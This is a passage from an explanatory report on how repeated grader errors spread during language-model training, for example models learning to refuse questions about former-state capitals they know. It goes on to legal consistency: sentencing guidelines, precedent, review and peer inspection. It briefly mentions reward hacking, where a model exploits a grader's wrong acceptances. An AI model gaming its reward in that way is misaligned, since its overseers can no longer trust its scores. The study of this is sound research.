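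Error rates that make a single round of selection unreliable do little harm over several rounds, provided that the grader's errors are independent each time. If the developer trains the model to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions, the model will be right 32% of the time in the next round. The grader is still nine times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. After the second round, 81% of the accepted answers are right, and after the third, 97%.

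## What a model learns from errors its grader repeats

A grader's errors are often not independent from one round to the next. Zhu and Kang criticise experiments that flip verdicts at random because the checkers in such training are usually programs with fixed rules, which misjudge the same answer in the same way every time. Model graders also repeat most of their mistakes.

When a grader repeats a mistake, a model in training could memorise that a certain answer to a certain question earns a reward, or it could learn a general rule and apply it to new questions. Yue and Vance trained models 814 times to find out which happens.

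### Learning when to say "I don't know"

The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each run used 750 short factual questions and lasted 120 steps, so the model was given each question about five times and produced eight answers each time. As before, an accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The researchers then tested the model on about 750 new questions.

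The study compared several graders: the answer key, five small language models that saw only the question and the answer being graded, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and one of the small models with the correct answer in its prompt. It also included artificial graders built to make errors in chosen places.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the small graders were too lenient to teach restraint. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with Qwen3.5-9B as its grader, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, each grader accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, which required a threshold of at least 0.97 for three of the graders. At a milder setting, each grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

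On one set of questions, 83% of the untrained Llama's answers were right. A strict grader that accepts only 35% of the answers must therefore reject at least 1 − 35/83, or 58%, of the right ones, however well it can tell right from wrong. Which right answers it rejects depends on the grader's own judgments.

### What stayed with the training questions

The wrong answers that a grader rewarded in training hardly carried over to new questions. A grader rewarded its own model's wrong answers more often than other graders did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but 3 points on new ones. The result was clearer still with the artificial grader that used a hash to choose which wrong answers to reward. After training, it rewarded 83–85% of its model's wrong answers to training questions and 35–36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would produce.

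Models learned little of their graders' correct knowledge either. For comparison, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and had it say "I don't know" on the questions where the samples agreed least. It said this as often as the trained model did. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those whose grader saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The graders' knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. A reward can only favour answers the model already gives, and the model has to answer new questions without a grader.

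Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result in programming. Unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2.

### What spread to a whole category

The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly. At its strictest setting, Qwen3.5-9B rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then asked the trained model about 187 other former-state capitals that it had known before training. It said "I don't know" to 98% of these questions, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had got right in all 32 samples. It refused only about 1% of questions about present-day capitals it knew.

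The reward can cause this. Suppose Llama answers a question eight times, saying "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once. If the grader accepts "Rome", the refusal gets a lower reward than the other answers and an advantage of −2.65. If the grader rejects "Rome", only the refusal is rewarded, and its advantage is +2.65. Training then makes refusal more likely on this question and, apparently, on similar ones.

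Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until the models trained with it refused equally often overall, Llama stopped answering 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, they graded the right answers with a fixed list of Qwen3.5-9B's rejections at the milder setting. They made two versions of the list, one that accepted all twelve former-state answers and one that rejected them all. Across three runs with each version, Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capitals after training with the first (range 0–13%) and 90% after training with the second (range 79–100%).

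A similar test used a stricter grader's rejections and changed the twelve verdicts in steps, with two runs per setting:

| Former-state answers rejected in training | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The trained models also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their graders did. One strict grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama models trained with that grader refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

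The models could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases, Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. In other runs, though, knowledge was lost. On another set of questions, the answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended up refusing everything. When forced to answer, those models were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

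### Which repeated errors spread

Yue and Vance compared errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means the effect did not carry over, and 1 means it was equally strong on new questions.

| Error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarding wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
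| Rewarding wrong answers that other graders reject | 0.09 |
| A strict grader's own wrong rejections | 0.17–0.27 |
| Rewarding long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A grader can repeat an error throughout training and still affect only the model's answers to the training questions. The effect spreads to other questions when the model can recognise the pattern in the grader's errors from the question or from the form of its own answer.

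Training can easily make a model's answers longer. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using the same rubrics with five graders. With one of the graders, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. Scores on a medical test ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the grader, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model, so the choice of grader affected scores about as much as training did.

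*QUBRIC* (2026) found less difference. The models trained with its three graders were of comparable quality, although one grader rewarded longer answers and the model trained with it hit the length limit more often. A model can evidently learn a grader's preference without much change in the model's overall score.

### Wrong rejections that a model can work around

Egashira and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about wrong rejections. In their experiments with long sums, a checker that rejected right answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving.

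Wrong acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer led to fewer wrong acceptances at the start but worse results, so the initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome.

The models in the two studies could avoid wrong rejections in different ways. A model doing sums could earn the reward by writing the right number differently, but it gained nothing by declining to answer. Llama had no acceptable way to say "Rome", but it could earn 0.5 by saying "I don't know". Yue and Vance also tested directly whether wrong rejections spread more than wrong acceptances because they are easier to predict, and found no clear difference. Models can also learn to exploit a grader's wrong acceptances, a separate problem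 known as reward hacking.

### Why accuracy and refusal rates hid the loss

A developer would normally check how often a trained model is right and how often it refuses. In the test with twelve hand-set verdicts, the models that had lost the category refused 6% of ordinary test questions, compared with 8% for the models that had kept it. The ordinary test contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew, so losing all of them would change the test's results by about 1.5 percentage points.

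Strict graders mostly moved models' refusals from one kind of question to another. Out of every 100 new questions, models trained with these graders refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, while models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. Yue and Vance recommend counting the grader's rejections for each kind of question before training, and the model's refusals for each kind afterwards.

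The researchers tested this on questions of the form "In what country is X?", which the graders had often rejected. On new questions of this kind that Llama had been sure of and got right, the versions trained on the graders' decisions refused to answer 83%. Training with random rejections led to refusals on 42%, and training with the answer key led to refusals on 3%. Counting rejections by type of question reveals a pattern only if someone has sorted the questions in the right way. For example, the capital questions as a whole had a low rejection rate, because most were about familiar present-day countries.

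### Why a majority of five graders did not help

A majority vote removes an error if most of the graders don't make it. Yue and Vance trained models with a majority vote of five graders, set to accept 35% of answers. The majority rejected ten of Llama's twelve answers about former states and eleven of Qwen's. When asked new questions about former states, the trained models refused to give 95% and 85% of the capitals they had known. The graders came from different developers, but when one rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

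This result depends partly on the threshold. The majority was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a looser threshold, it would have rejected only four of Llama's twelve answers and two of Qwen's, but the researchers did not train a model with that threshold.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap weakens a panel. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

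k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine graders from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula, they were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes, and an unlimited number of equally correlated graders would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were worth 3.5 votes, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

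The formula also applies to one checker's verdicts on several answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's errors on eight answers to the same question, which makes the eight verdicts worth about 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may reflect how hard each question is, but checkers also fail on particular forms of answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures on forms it was meant to handle.

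Developers can still use disagreement between graders. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a model on the average of two graders' scores, and it scored 0.307. Models trained with each grader separately scored 0.296 and 0.338. When they gave no weight to the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. This method can remove an error that only one grader makes, but not a doubt about former states that both graders share.

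Yue and Vance avoided the graders' doubts by letting the untrained model grade itself. If at least 20 of its 32 sampled answers to a question agreed, that answer earned the reward. Otherwise, only "I don't know" did. Across six combinations of model and question set, training this way scored an average of 0.2 points below training with the answer key. The trained models answered "I don't know" for only 9–11% of the capitals of former states that they could name before training. The method did 3.4 points worse where Qwen's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. Developers therefore still need some correct answers to check how much agreement to require.

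### How a fixed order or prompt makes errors persistent

A developer's set-up can decide whether position bias is a fresh or a persistent error. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a grader that scored 75.8% on one test with the answers in one order and 29.6% with them reversed. Suppose these are its chances of choosing the better answer, X, over Y when X comes first and when X comes second. Over 100 gradings of the same pair, the expected results are:

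| Order | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 76 | 24 |
| Y always first | 30 | 70 |
| Random each time | 53 | 47 |

If Y always comes first, the worse answer gets more than twice as many rewards as the better one, and grading the pair again only repeats the mistake. If the order is random, the position effect changes from one grading to the next and averages out. The better answer then gets slightly more rewards, so training moves slowly in the right direction.

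A fixed order does less harm if every answer in a group is compared with the same alternative and shown in the same position. The bias then raises or lowers all their scores, and subtracting the group's mean removes the part that is the same for every answer but not the part that varies from pair to pair.

Showing the grader each pair of answers in both orders removes the position effect from each comparison. Suppose a grader gives a positive score when it prefers the first answer, and scores a pair +2 with X first and +1 with Y first. Half the difference, 0.5, is its preference for X. Half the sum, 1.5, is its preference for the first position. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) split scores this way and found that the position part was on average 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on the answers. Randomizing the order balances the position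 effect across many examples but leaves it in each score.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how the developers arranged 16 answers in a ring and compared each with its neighbours, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer came first once and second once, so a constant preference for one position cancelled out. There seem to be no published training runs that compare a fixed order with a random one, so it is unclear how much these methods improve the trained model.

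The wording of the grader's instructions can also cause repeated errors. Suppose a developer has five versions of the instructions, and only one makes the grader reject correct answers about former states. If the developer always uses that version, those answers score 0 while "I don't know" scores 0.5, so the model learns to say "I don't know". If the developer picks a version at random for each grading, the same answers score 0.8 on average, and the model learns to answer. Varying the instructions does not help if the grader rejects the same correct answers under every wording.

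The layout of a rubric can also create persistent errors. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that graders favour some scores because of their position in the list of options. A grader that always sees the options in the same order would repeat this bias every time. A low temperature, such as the 0.1 used for the grader in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), does not remove such errors.

### How far the 814 runs can be generalised

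Yue and Vance's evidence is strong for the twelve verdicts, because they changed those verdicts and kept the rest of the training the same. However, it covers only short factual questions and brief training that adjusted a small set of added parameters. The runs also used a KL penalty, and without it 22–94% of answers to new questions changed, so the finding that knowledge survives may not hold for other training methods. Most settings had two to six runs, and at the milder threshold the losses from one grader ranged from 10% to 68%.

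In 446 further runs with three smaller models, the graders' errors still spread, but more weakly. The researchers also looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests that a model could decline. The graders' wrong rejections did not cluster by category there, so the researchers trained no models on that task. Larger models and longer answers remain untested.

### A judge's doubt that becomes a rule

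Repeated rulings can turn one judge's doubt into something like a legal rule. Suppose a judge is slightly sceptical of oral agreements between relatives and rejects eleven of the first twelve claims based on them. Lawyers then advise later clients not to sue, including some whose claims the judge would have accepted. Llama similarly went too far, refusing 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own strict grader would have accepted.

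In both cases, the pattern can then keep itself going. The judge stops seeing claims that might have led to a different ruling. Once a model says "I don't know" in all eight of its attempts at a question, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question.

The comparison fails in other ways. A claimant may be able to appeal or find another judge, but each model had the same grader or panel throughout training. A judge also usually gives reasons, so a lawyer can argue that the next case is different. The grader gave Llama only a number, and a slight doubt about "Rome" produced the same 0 as certainty that it was wrong. Nobody wrote down the rule Llama learned from those zeros, so Yue and Vance had to compile a list of 335 past and present states to measure it.

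## Whether guidelines, precedent and review make courts more consistent

Legal systems try to make decisions more consistent in several ways. A commission can write numerical guidelines, a court can bind its judges to earlier decisions, a database can show judges how others handled similar cases, and a colleague or superior can review the result. Researchers know much less about the effects of precedent than about those of the federal sentencing guidelines, which they have studied most closely because random assignment of cases lets them compare judges before and after each change in the law.

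### How each device works

Numerical guidelines narrow the range of sentences a judge chooses from. Under the federal guidelines, kidnapping starts at offence level 32, which gives a defendant with little or no criminal record a range of 121 to 151 months. A defendant who accepts responsibility can get three levels off, which lowers the range to 87 to 108 months. The top of a range exceeds the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. If two judges agree on the facts and stay within the range, their sentences therefore can't differ by much, even if one judge is harsher. Their sentences can still differ a great deal if they disagree about a fact or if one of them leaves the range.

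Courts that follow precedent decide new cases by comparing them with earlier ones. Suppose a court rules that a hotel must pay for a coat stolen from its cloakroom. If another guest's laptop is stolen from the cloakroom, a judge can decide by analogy that the hotel must pay, because both guests had handed over their property for safekeeping. If a coat disappears from a chair in the hotel restaurant, the hotel's lawyer will try to distinguish the case by arguing that the guest never gave the coat to anyone. A court with enough authority can also overrule the original decision, for example by holding that hotels must pay only if they were careless. In the federal appeals courts, panels of three judges hear most cases, and a panel's published decision binds later panels. Normally only the Supreme Court or a larger group of the court's own judges, sitting "en banc", can overrule it.

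A collection of similar cases can inform judges without binding them. Since 2020, China's Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases in some situations, such as when the law on a question is unclear. Judges are supposed to follow the "guiding cases" that the court selects, but they may treat most other decisions as references only. Whoever designs such a search has to choose which facts make two cases similar, and judges may disagree about which ones do.

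The effect of reviewing a decision depends on how much the reviewer defers to whoever made it. Appeal judges who review a question "de novo" decide it for themselves. Under the "abuse of discretion" standard, they overturn a decision only if it was unreasonable.

### Following a decision that seems wrong

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Precedent* (1987) that a duty to follow past decisions matters only when a judge would otherwise decide differently. A judge who finds an earlier ruling convincing has learned from it and would follow it without a duty. The duty must therefore rest on reasons for repeating a decision that seems mistaken. Schauer discussed several, including fairness to people in the same position, predictability, and saving judges effort.

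*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) collects similar arguments from judges. Louis Brandeis thought that settling a legal question usually matters more than settling it correctly, because people can plan around a settled rule. Benjamin Cardozo warned that judges could hardly cope with their work if they reopened every past decision in every case. Copus adds that past decisions combine the judgment of many people, which a single panel is unlikely to surpass.

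Critics object that precedent locks in early mistakes. Suppose that 100 cases raise the same question, that the question has a right answer, and that each judge has a 70% chance of finding it. If the judges decide separately, about 70 cases come out right, and any two cases come out the same way 58% of the time. If the first ruling binds the other judges, all 100 cases come out the same way, with a 70% chance that they are all right and a 30% chance that they are all wrong. The expected number of errors is 30 under both systems, so precedent makes the cases consistent without making them less accurate on average, but a wrong first ruling is repeated in every case.

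Precedent does reduce accuracy if later judges would have done better than the first one, for instance because they had heard more arguments or seen how the rule worked. A court can lower this risk by having more judges decide the cases that set precedent. If eleven judges, the usual number for an en banc hearing in the Ninth Circuit (the appeals court for nine western states), each have a 70% chance of being right and vote independently, their majority is right 92% of the time. But if a misconception is common and each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 25% of the time. Voting then makes a wrong decision more likely than if one judge decided alone, much as the majority vote of five model graders confirmed their shared doubts about former states.

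How much an early error matters also depends on who can correct it. Brandeis accepted that courts should often keep even a seriously mistaken ruling if the legislature could change the law. He thought the Supreme Court should be more willing to overrule its decisions about the Constitution, because Congress cannot change the Constitution by passing a law.

### Sentences before and after 1987

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) examined whether the sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, reduced differences between judges' sentences. Stith had just criticised the guidelines in *Fear of Judging*, so she had no obvious reason to favour finding that they worked.

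The study covers 77,201 cases from 26 federal courthouses between July 1981 and December 1993. Anderson and colleagues kept only courthouses where each judge's mix of drug, violent, fraud and other cases looked consistent with random assignment. They left out judges with fewer than 30 cases in a two-year period. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because the courts had randomly assigned all the cases, not only those that ended in conviction.

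Because chance alone makes judges' averages differ a little, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of the spread was real.

| | 1986–87 | 1988–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap between two judges in the same courthouse | 17% of the average sentence | 11% of the average sentence |
| The same gap in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Average sentence, counting cases without prison as zero | 29 months | 35 months |

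The gap shrank by about a third as a percentage of sentence length but only by a fifth in months, because sentences got longer. Based on the study's standard error, the true fall was probably between 2 and 10 percentage points.

Sentences in 1986–87 ranged from nothing to several decades, with a standard deviation of 57 months, so differences between judges' averages made up less than 1% of the variance. Reporting only that percentage makes the judge seem unimportant, but a gap of 4.9 months can matter a lot to a defendant.

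It is less certain that the guidelines caused the fall. The largest drop came in 1988–89, when only about half of the newly filed cases led to sentences under the guidelines. The guidelines did not apply to crimes committed before November 1987, and some judges waited to use them until the Supreme Court had upheld them. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the mandatory minimum sentences Congress created for drug crimes in 1986 also contributed substantially. The most cautious comparison followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90 and left out the transitional year. It showed a fall of about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But a change in the mix of crimes does not explain the overall result, because the gap still fell after the researchers adjusted for it.

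Prisoners may also have gained less than these figures suggest. Before 1987, a parole board decided when most prisoners went home, using its own table based on the crime and the prisoner's record. This probably evened out some of the differences between judges. The law that created the sentencing guidelines abolished parole, so the guidelines partly replaced an older system that had adjusted time served rather than the sentence announced in court.

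Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, used the same kind of natural experiment and reached a similar conclusion. Their most comparable analysis followed 42 judges in nine courthouses. Differences between judges accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. The three researchers, two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, called this a "modest but meaningful" success. Some kinds of case showed no improvement, others improved only in some cities, and regional differences in drug trafficking sentences seem to have grown.

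Both studies compare judges' averages, so they measure only level noise. The guidelines may well have reduced pattern noise too, since they fix how much weight a gun or a prior conviction should get, but these studies can't show whether they did.

These findings do not show that sentences became more accurate under the guidelines. Between 1986–87 and 1992–93, the share of cases ending in conviction without prison fell from 33% to 24%, and the average sentence rose from 29 to 38 months. Those changes were an improvement only if sentences in the 1980s had been too short. Anderson and colleagues contrast the guidelines with a system that reduces disparity without greatly lengthening sentences.

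### When the guidelines became advisory

A second test came in 2005, when the Supreme Court's *Booker* decision made the guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled.

Yang's 2013 draft of the article shows when the increase happened. The Sentencing Commission's records do not identify the judge, so Yang matched them to records that do by comparing details such as the court, the month, the length of the sentence and the size of any fine. She then removed courthouses where defendants' age, sex, race, education or number of dependents differed too much between judges for cases to have been assigned at random. That left 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses.

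In the table, a "harsh" or "lenient" judge is one standard deviation from the courthouse average, after adjusting for the offence and the defendant's record. The last column counts only sentences below the guideline range that did not result from a prosecutor's request.

| Period | Extra prison time from a harsh judge | The same, without mandatory minimum cases | Extra chance that a lenient judge goes below the range |
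|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000–Apr 2003: binding guidelines, deferential review | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003–Jan 2005: binding guidelines, strict review | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005–Nov 2007: advisory guidelines | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| Dec 2007–Sept 2009: advisory guidelines, deferential review | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

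The extra prison time did double, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still binding. In cases without a mandatory minimum, a harsh judge added about as much time in the last period as in the months just before *Booker*. Making the guidelines advisory therefore can't explain the whole rise.

The last column fits the expected pattern much better. In 2003 Congress told appeal courts to review departures from the guidelines de novo, and judges became more alike in how often they went below the range. They became less alike after *Booker*, and the differences grew again after the Supreme Court restored deferential review in December 2007. Binding rules and strict appeals seem to control whether judges leave the range, while other factors also affect how much their sentences differ. *Booker* applied to every federal court on the same day, so there is no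 unaffected group of judges for comparison.

The effect of the old rules may also fade as judges retire. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* departed from the guidelines more often than judges who had worked under them when they were binding. In a 2010 Sentencing Commission survey of judges, 75% said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory guidelines in force before *Booker*.

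More discretion can increase bias as well as noise. In *Free at Last*, Yang found that after *Booker*, black defendants' sentences rose by two months relative to those of white defendants, or about 4% of the average sentence. The difference was larger among judges appointed after the decision. But binding rules had also produced a racial gap, through the crack cocaine penalties, so the history of federal sentencing does not clearly show whether rules or discretion lead to less racial bias.

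### What prosecutors do with the power that judges lose

In Yang's figures, judges differ more when cases with mandatory minimums are included, even though the same floor applies whoever hears the case. Leaving those cases out cuts the difference between judges by more than a third in the last period and by almost half in the one before. She attributes this to prosecutors applying the minimums unevenly. They can replace the original charges with a "superseding indictment" after they learn which judge has the case.

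Suppose a lenient judge would give a defendant 3 years and a harsh judge would give 6. If prosecutors respond to the lenient judge by adding a charge with a 10-year minimum, the defendant gets 10 years from the lenient judge and 6 from the harsh one. The sentence still depends on which judge is assigned, but the lenient judge now gives the longer one. A reformer who saw only the sentences might restrict judges further and make the problem worse.

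Prosecutors' offices also differ. Anderson and colleagues report that in 49.3% of cases in eastern Pennsylvania in 1994, the defendant got a sentence reduction for helping prosecutors. In Connecticut, where a committee had to approve each request for such a reduction, the figure was 8.5%. Studies that compare judges within one courthouse miss such differences because all the judges there deal with the same prosecutors.

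Good evidence therefore supports the objection that discretion simply moved to prosecutors, but none of these studies measured how much disparity moved. Prosecutors already had wide discretion before 1987, but a judge or parole board could offset some of it. The guidelines took away much of their power to do so. Total disparity could have risen even though judges' sentencing became more alike, or it could have fallen by less than the studies of judges suggest.

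### Precedent in crowded appeal courts

Precedent can guide later judges only if courts produce it. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Is Unpublished Unequal?*, found that federal appeals courts had resolved more than 87% of appeals over five years through "unpublished" opinions. These opinions are usually public, but they do not bind later panels and typically give only brief reasons. In a 2001 case, the Ninth Circuit ordered a lawyer to explain why he should not be disciplined for citing one. Lawyers may now cite unpublished decisions issued since 2007, but panels may still disagree with them.

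Copus blames the shortage of precedent on the courts' workload, which grew by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010. Judges used to read their colleagues' draft opinions before publication, but some of the larger courts have stopped doing this. The share of cases reheard en banc fell from 1.5% in 1964 to 0.19% by the time he wrote. One Ninth Circuit judge told Congress that more than 3,000 combinations of judges could hear a case there, and that different panels may apply the same holding differently to similar facts.

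Copus and Ryan Hübert estimated that at least 40% of the Ninth Circuit's civil cases between 1995 and 2013 could have come out differently before another panel. This does not mean that two randomly chosen panels would disagree 40% of the time. If one panel in ten would reverse a particular decision, for example, two random panels would disagree about it only 18% of the time. In a later paper, *Jackpot Justice?* (2023), they found significantly more disagreement between panels in the Ninth Circuit than in the Second Circuit. The Ninth Circuit's inconsistency was about three times what judges often describe as standard.

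These figures show that a court with binding precedent can still be very inconsistent, but not how much less consistent the court would be without it, since there are no figures for the Ninth Circuit without precedent. The comparison with the Second Circuit can't isolate the effect of precedent either, because both courts use it and they differ in size and in the cases they hear.

Tyler's *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* comes closer to a direct test. In most courts, a statement in an opinion is a binding "holding" only if the outcome depended on it. Later judges may disregard the rest, which lawyers call "dictum". The Ninth Circuit adopted a broader definition, under which any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case is binding. Tyler found that the court then became more likely to follow its precedent in cases with a dispute over what counted as a holding. A rule about precedent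 can evidently change how judges treat past decisions, but this finding does not show whether similar cases then came out alike more often. A broader definition also makes more of a court's mistakes binding.

### Statistical precedent

Copus proposes supplementing ordinary precedent with "statistical precedent", an estimate of how often a court has reversed cases like the current one. The estimate is a probability with no reasons attached, and he wants judges to use it to decide which cases need more attention, not who should win.

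He illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary judge who searches the court's records. The court has reversed 16% of all civil appeals involving plaintiffs without a lawyer, but that category seems too broad. When the judge adds more details, only six cases match, too few to trust, and the court reversed four of them. Dropping one detail raises the number to 231 cases, of which the court reversed 21, but that detail may have been important. Narrowing the search makes the matching cases more similar but the reversal rate less stable. With just ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 kinds of case, so 10,000 past decisions would provide only about ten of each. A machine-learning program handles this by trying many combinations of facts and keeping those that best predict decisions it has not yet processed.

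Copus uses the predictions to estimate two quantities:

- The degree of error of a decision is the share of possible panels that would have decided the other way. If a panel reverses a case that only 10% of panels would reverse, its decision has a degree of error of 90%.
- The degree of instability of a case is the share of panels that would disagree with the majority. It is highest, at 50%, when panels would split evenly.

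He built a model from 16,357 Ninth Circuit civil decisions made between 1996 and 2010, and tested it on 1,890 decisions from 2011 and 2012. The model used facts such as the subject of the case, which side had won in the lower court, the lower-court judge, and who represented the parties, but not the text of the briefs or opinions. Panel decisions with a high estimated error were more likely to include a dissent, to do badly in later appeals and to be criticized in later opinions. Judges published their opinions more often in cases with high instability, and later courts cited those opinions more.

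"Error" in this scheme means disagreement with the court's other judges. Copus defends the definition partly with the majority-vote argument, which fails when most judges share a misconception. If panels have wrongly rejected a certain kind of claim for years, the scheme will assign a very high degree of error to the first panel that accepts one. The model also uses some facts that should have no bearing on the result, such as the identity of the lower-court judge. Using the estimates only to flag decisions for another look limits the harm, because the reviewing judges can still conclude that the unusual decision was right.

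Copus suggests that courts circulate unusual decisions to judges outside the panel, list the unpublished ones publicly, and publish more opinions in cases where panels would split. His test shows that a program can find decisions that other judges are likely to dispute. No court in the study acted on the predictions, so it is unknown whether doing so would make decisions more consistent.

### What reviewers catch and what they miss

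A busy reviewer may approve decisions without examining them properly. Staff attorneys in the Ninth Circuit have prepared about 40% of its rulings on the merits and presented them orally to panels of judges. Alex Kozinski, a former judge there, wrote that after a few dozen such cases the urge to approve whatever comes next becomes almost irresistible. Copus also cites research by Bert Huang, who found that two appeals courts reversed fewer civil decisions after a surge in immigration cases. A reversal rate can therefore fall because reviewers are looking less carefully, even if the decisions under review have not improved.

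The IRS has a separate system for checking audits that its examiners conduct by post. Quality reviewers grade a sample of closed audits on as many as 71 points. TIGTA's *Actions Are Needed to Strengthen the National Quality Review System* (2013) checked 127 of these audits again. In 65 of them, the examiner had made a mistake about penalties that the quality reviewer had not reported. The system had reported 95% quality on penalties.

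Many of the mistakes were omissions. A taxpayer who fails to keep adequate records can owe a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax. In nine cases, examiners refused deductions of more than $20,000 because the taxpayer had no documents to support them, but did not impose this penalty. The rules required examiners to consider penalties in every audit. The reviewers' checklist listed the item as "Penalty Computation", and four of the seven reviewers TIGTA interviewed thought they only had to check the arithmetic of any penalty the examiner had imposed. The other three also checked whether the examiner should have imposed one.

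The reviewers were inconsistent with one another, but the more serious problem was that anyone who read the item as a check of arithmetic would miss every omitted penalty. Reviewing more audits in the same way would only make the 95% figure look more precise. If all seven reviewers had read the item this narrowly, they would have been more consistent but less accurate. The item's wording seems to have mattered more than the reviewers' general competence, because TIGTA found few problems with the three other points it checked. The IRS agreed to look for mismatches between the rules and the checklist.

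Colleagues can also review each other's work before or after a decision, but the evidence from sentencing is discouraging. When the Brooklyn judges, who normally consulted two colleagues, decided alone in the 1974 experiment, their sentences were no closer to those of other judges. Discussing individual cases may have changed the sentences in those cases without giving the judges a common standard to apply on their own.

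A randomised trial among food inspectors had better results. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by the law professor Daniel Ho, describes how the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county assigned half of its inspectors to peer review for about four months. Pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurants and other food businesses, recorded violations separately, and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, although they had seen identical conditions. The department used these disagreements to find unclear parts of the health code and write guidance on them in weekly meetings.

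Ho then compared the two groups across more than 28,000 solo inspections. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors recorded by 17% to 19% and seemed to make them more consistent with one another. Unlike the judges in Brooklyn, the inspectors had written down an agreed reading of the rules. The extra violations suggest that inspectors became more accurate if they had previously been missing real problems. But the trial had no independent record of what was wrong in each kitchen, so some of the increase may have come from inspectors citing conditions they had been right to let pass.

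## Whether past decisions and written interpretations make model graders more consistent

The food inspectors near Seattle seemed to become more consistent after they wrote down how to read the unclear parts of the health code. Model graders also read the same written rules differently. Developers can give graders past decisions to follow, or rewrite a rule when graders disagree about it. Both methods can make verdicts more alike, but they can also spread an old mistake or change what a rule requires.

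### How far graders disagree about the same rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Developers use such documents in both training and testing, so a grader's reading of them can affect the training signal. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three graders the full Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

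| Graders | Responses each flagged as a problem | Disagreement if they differed only in strictness | Actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
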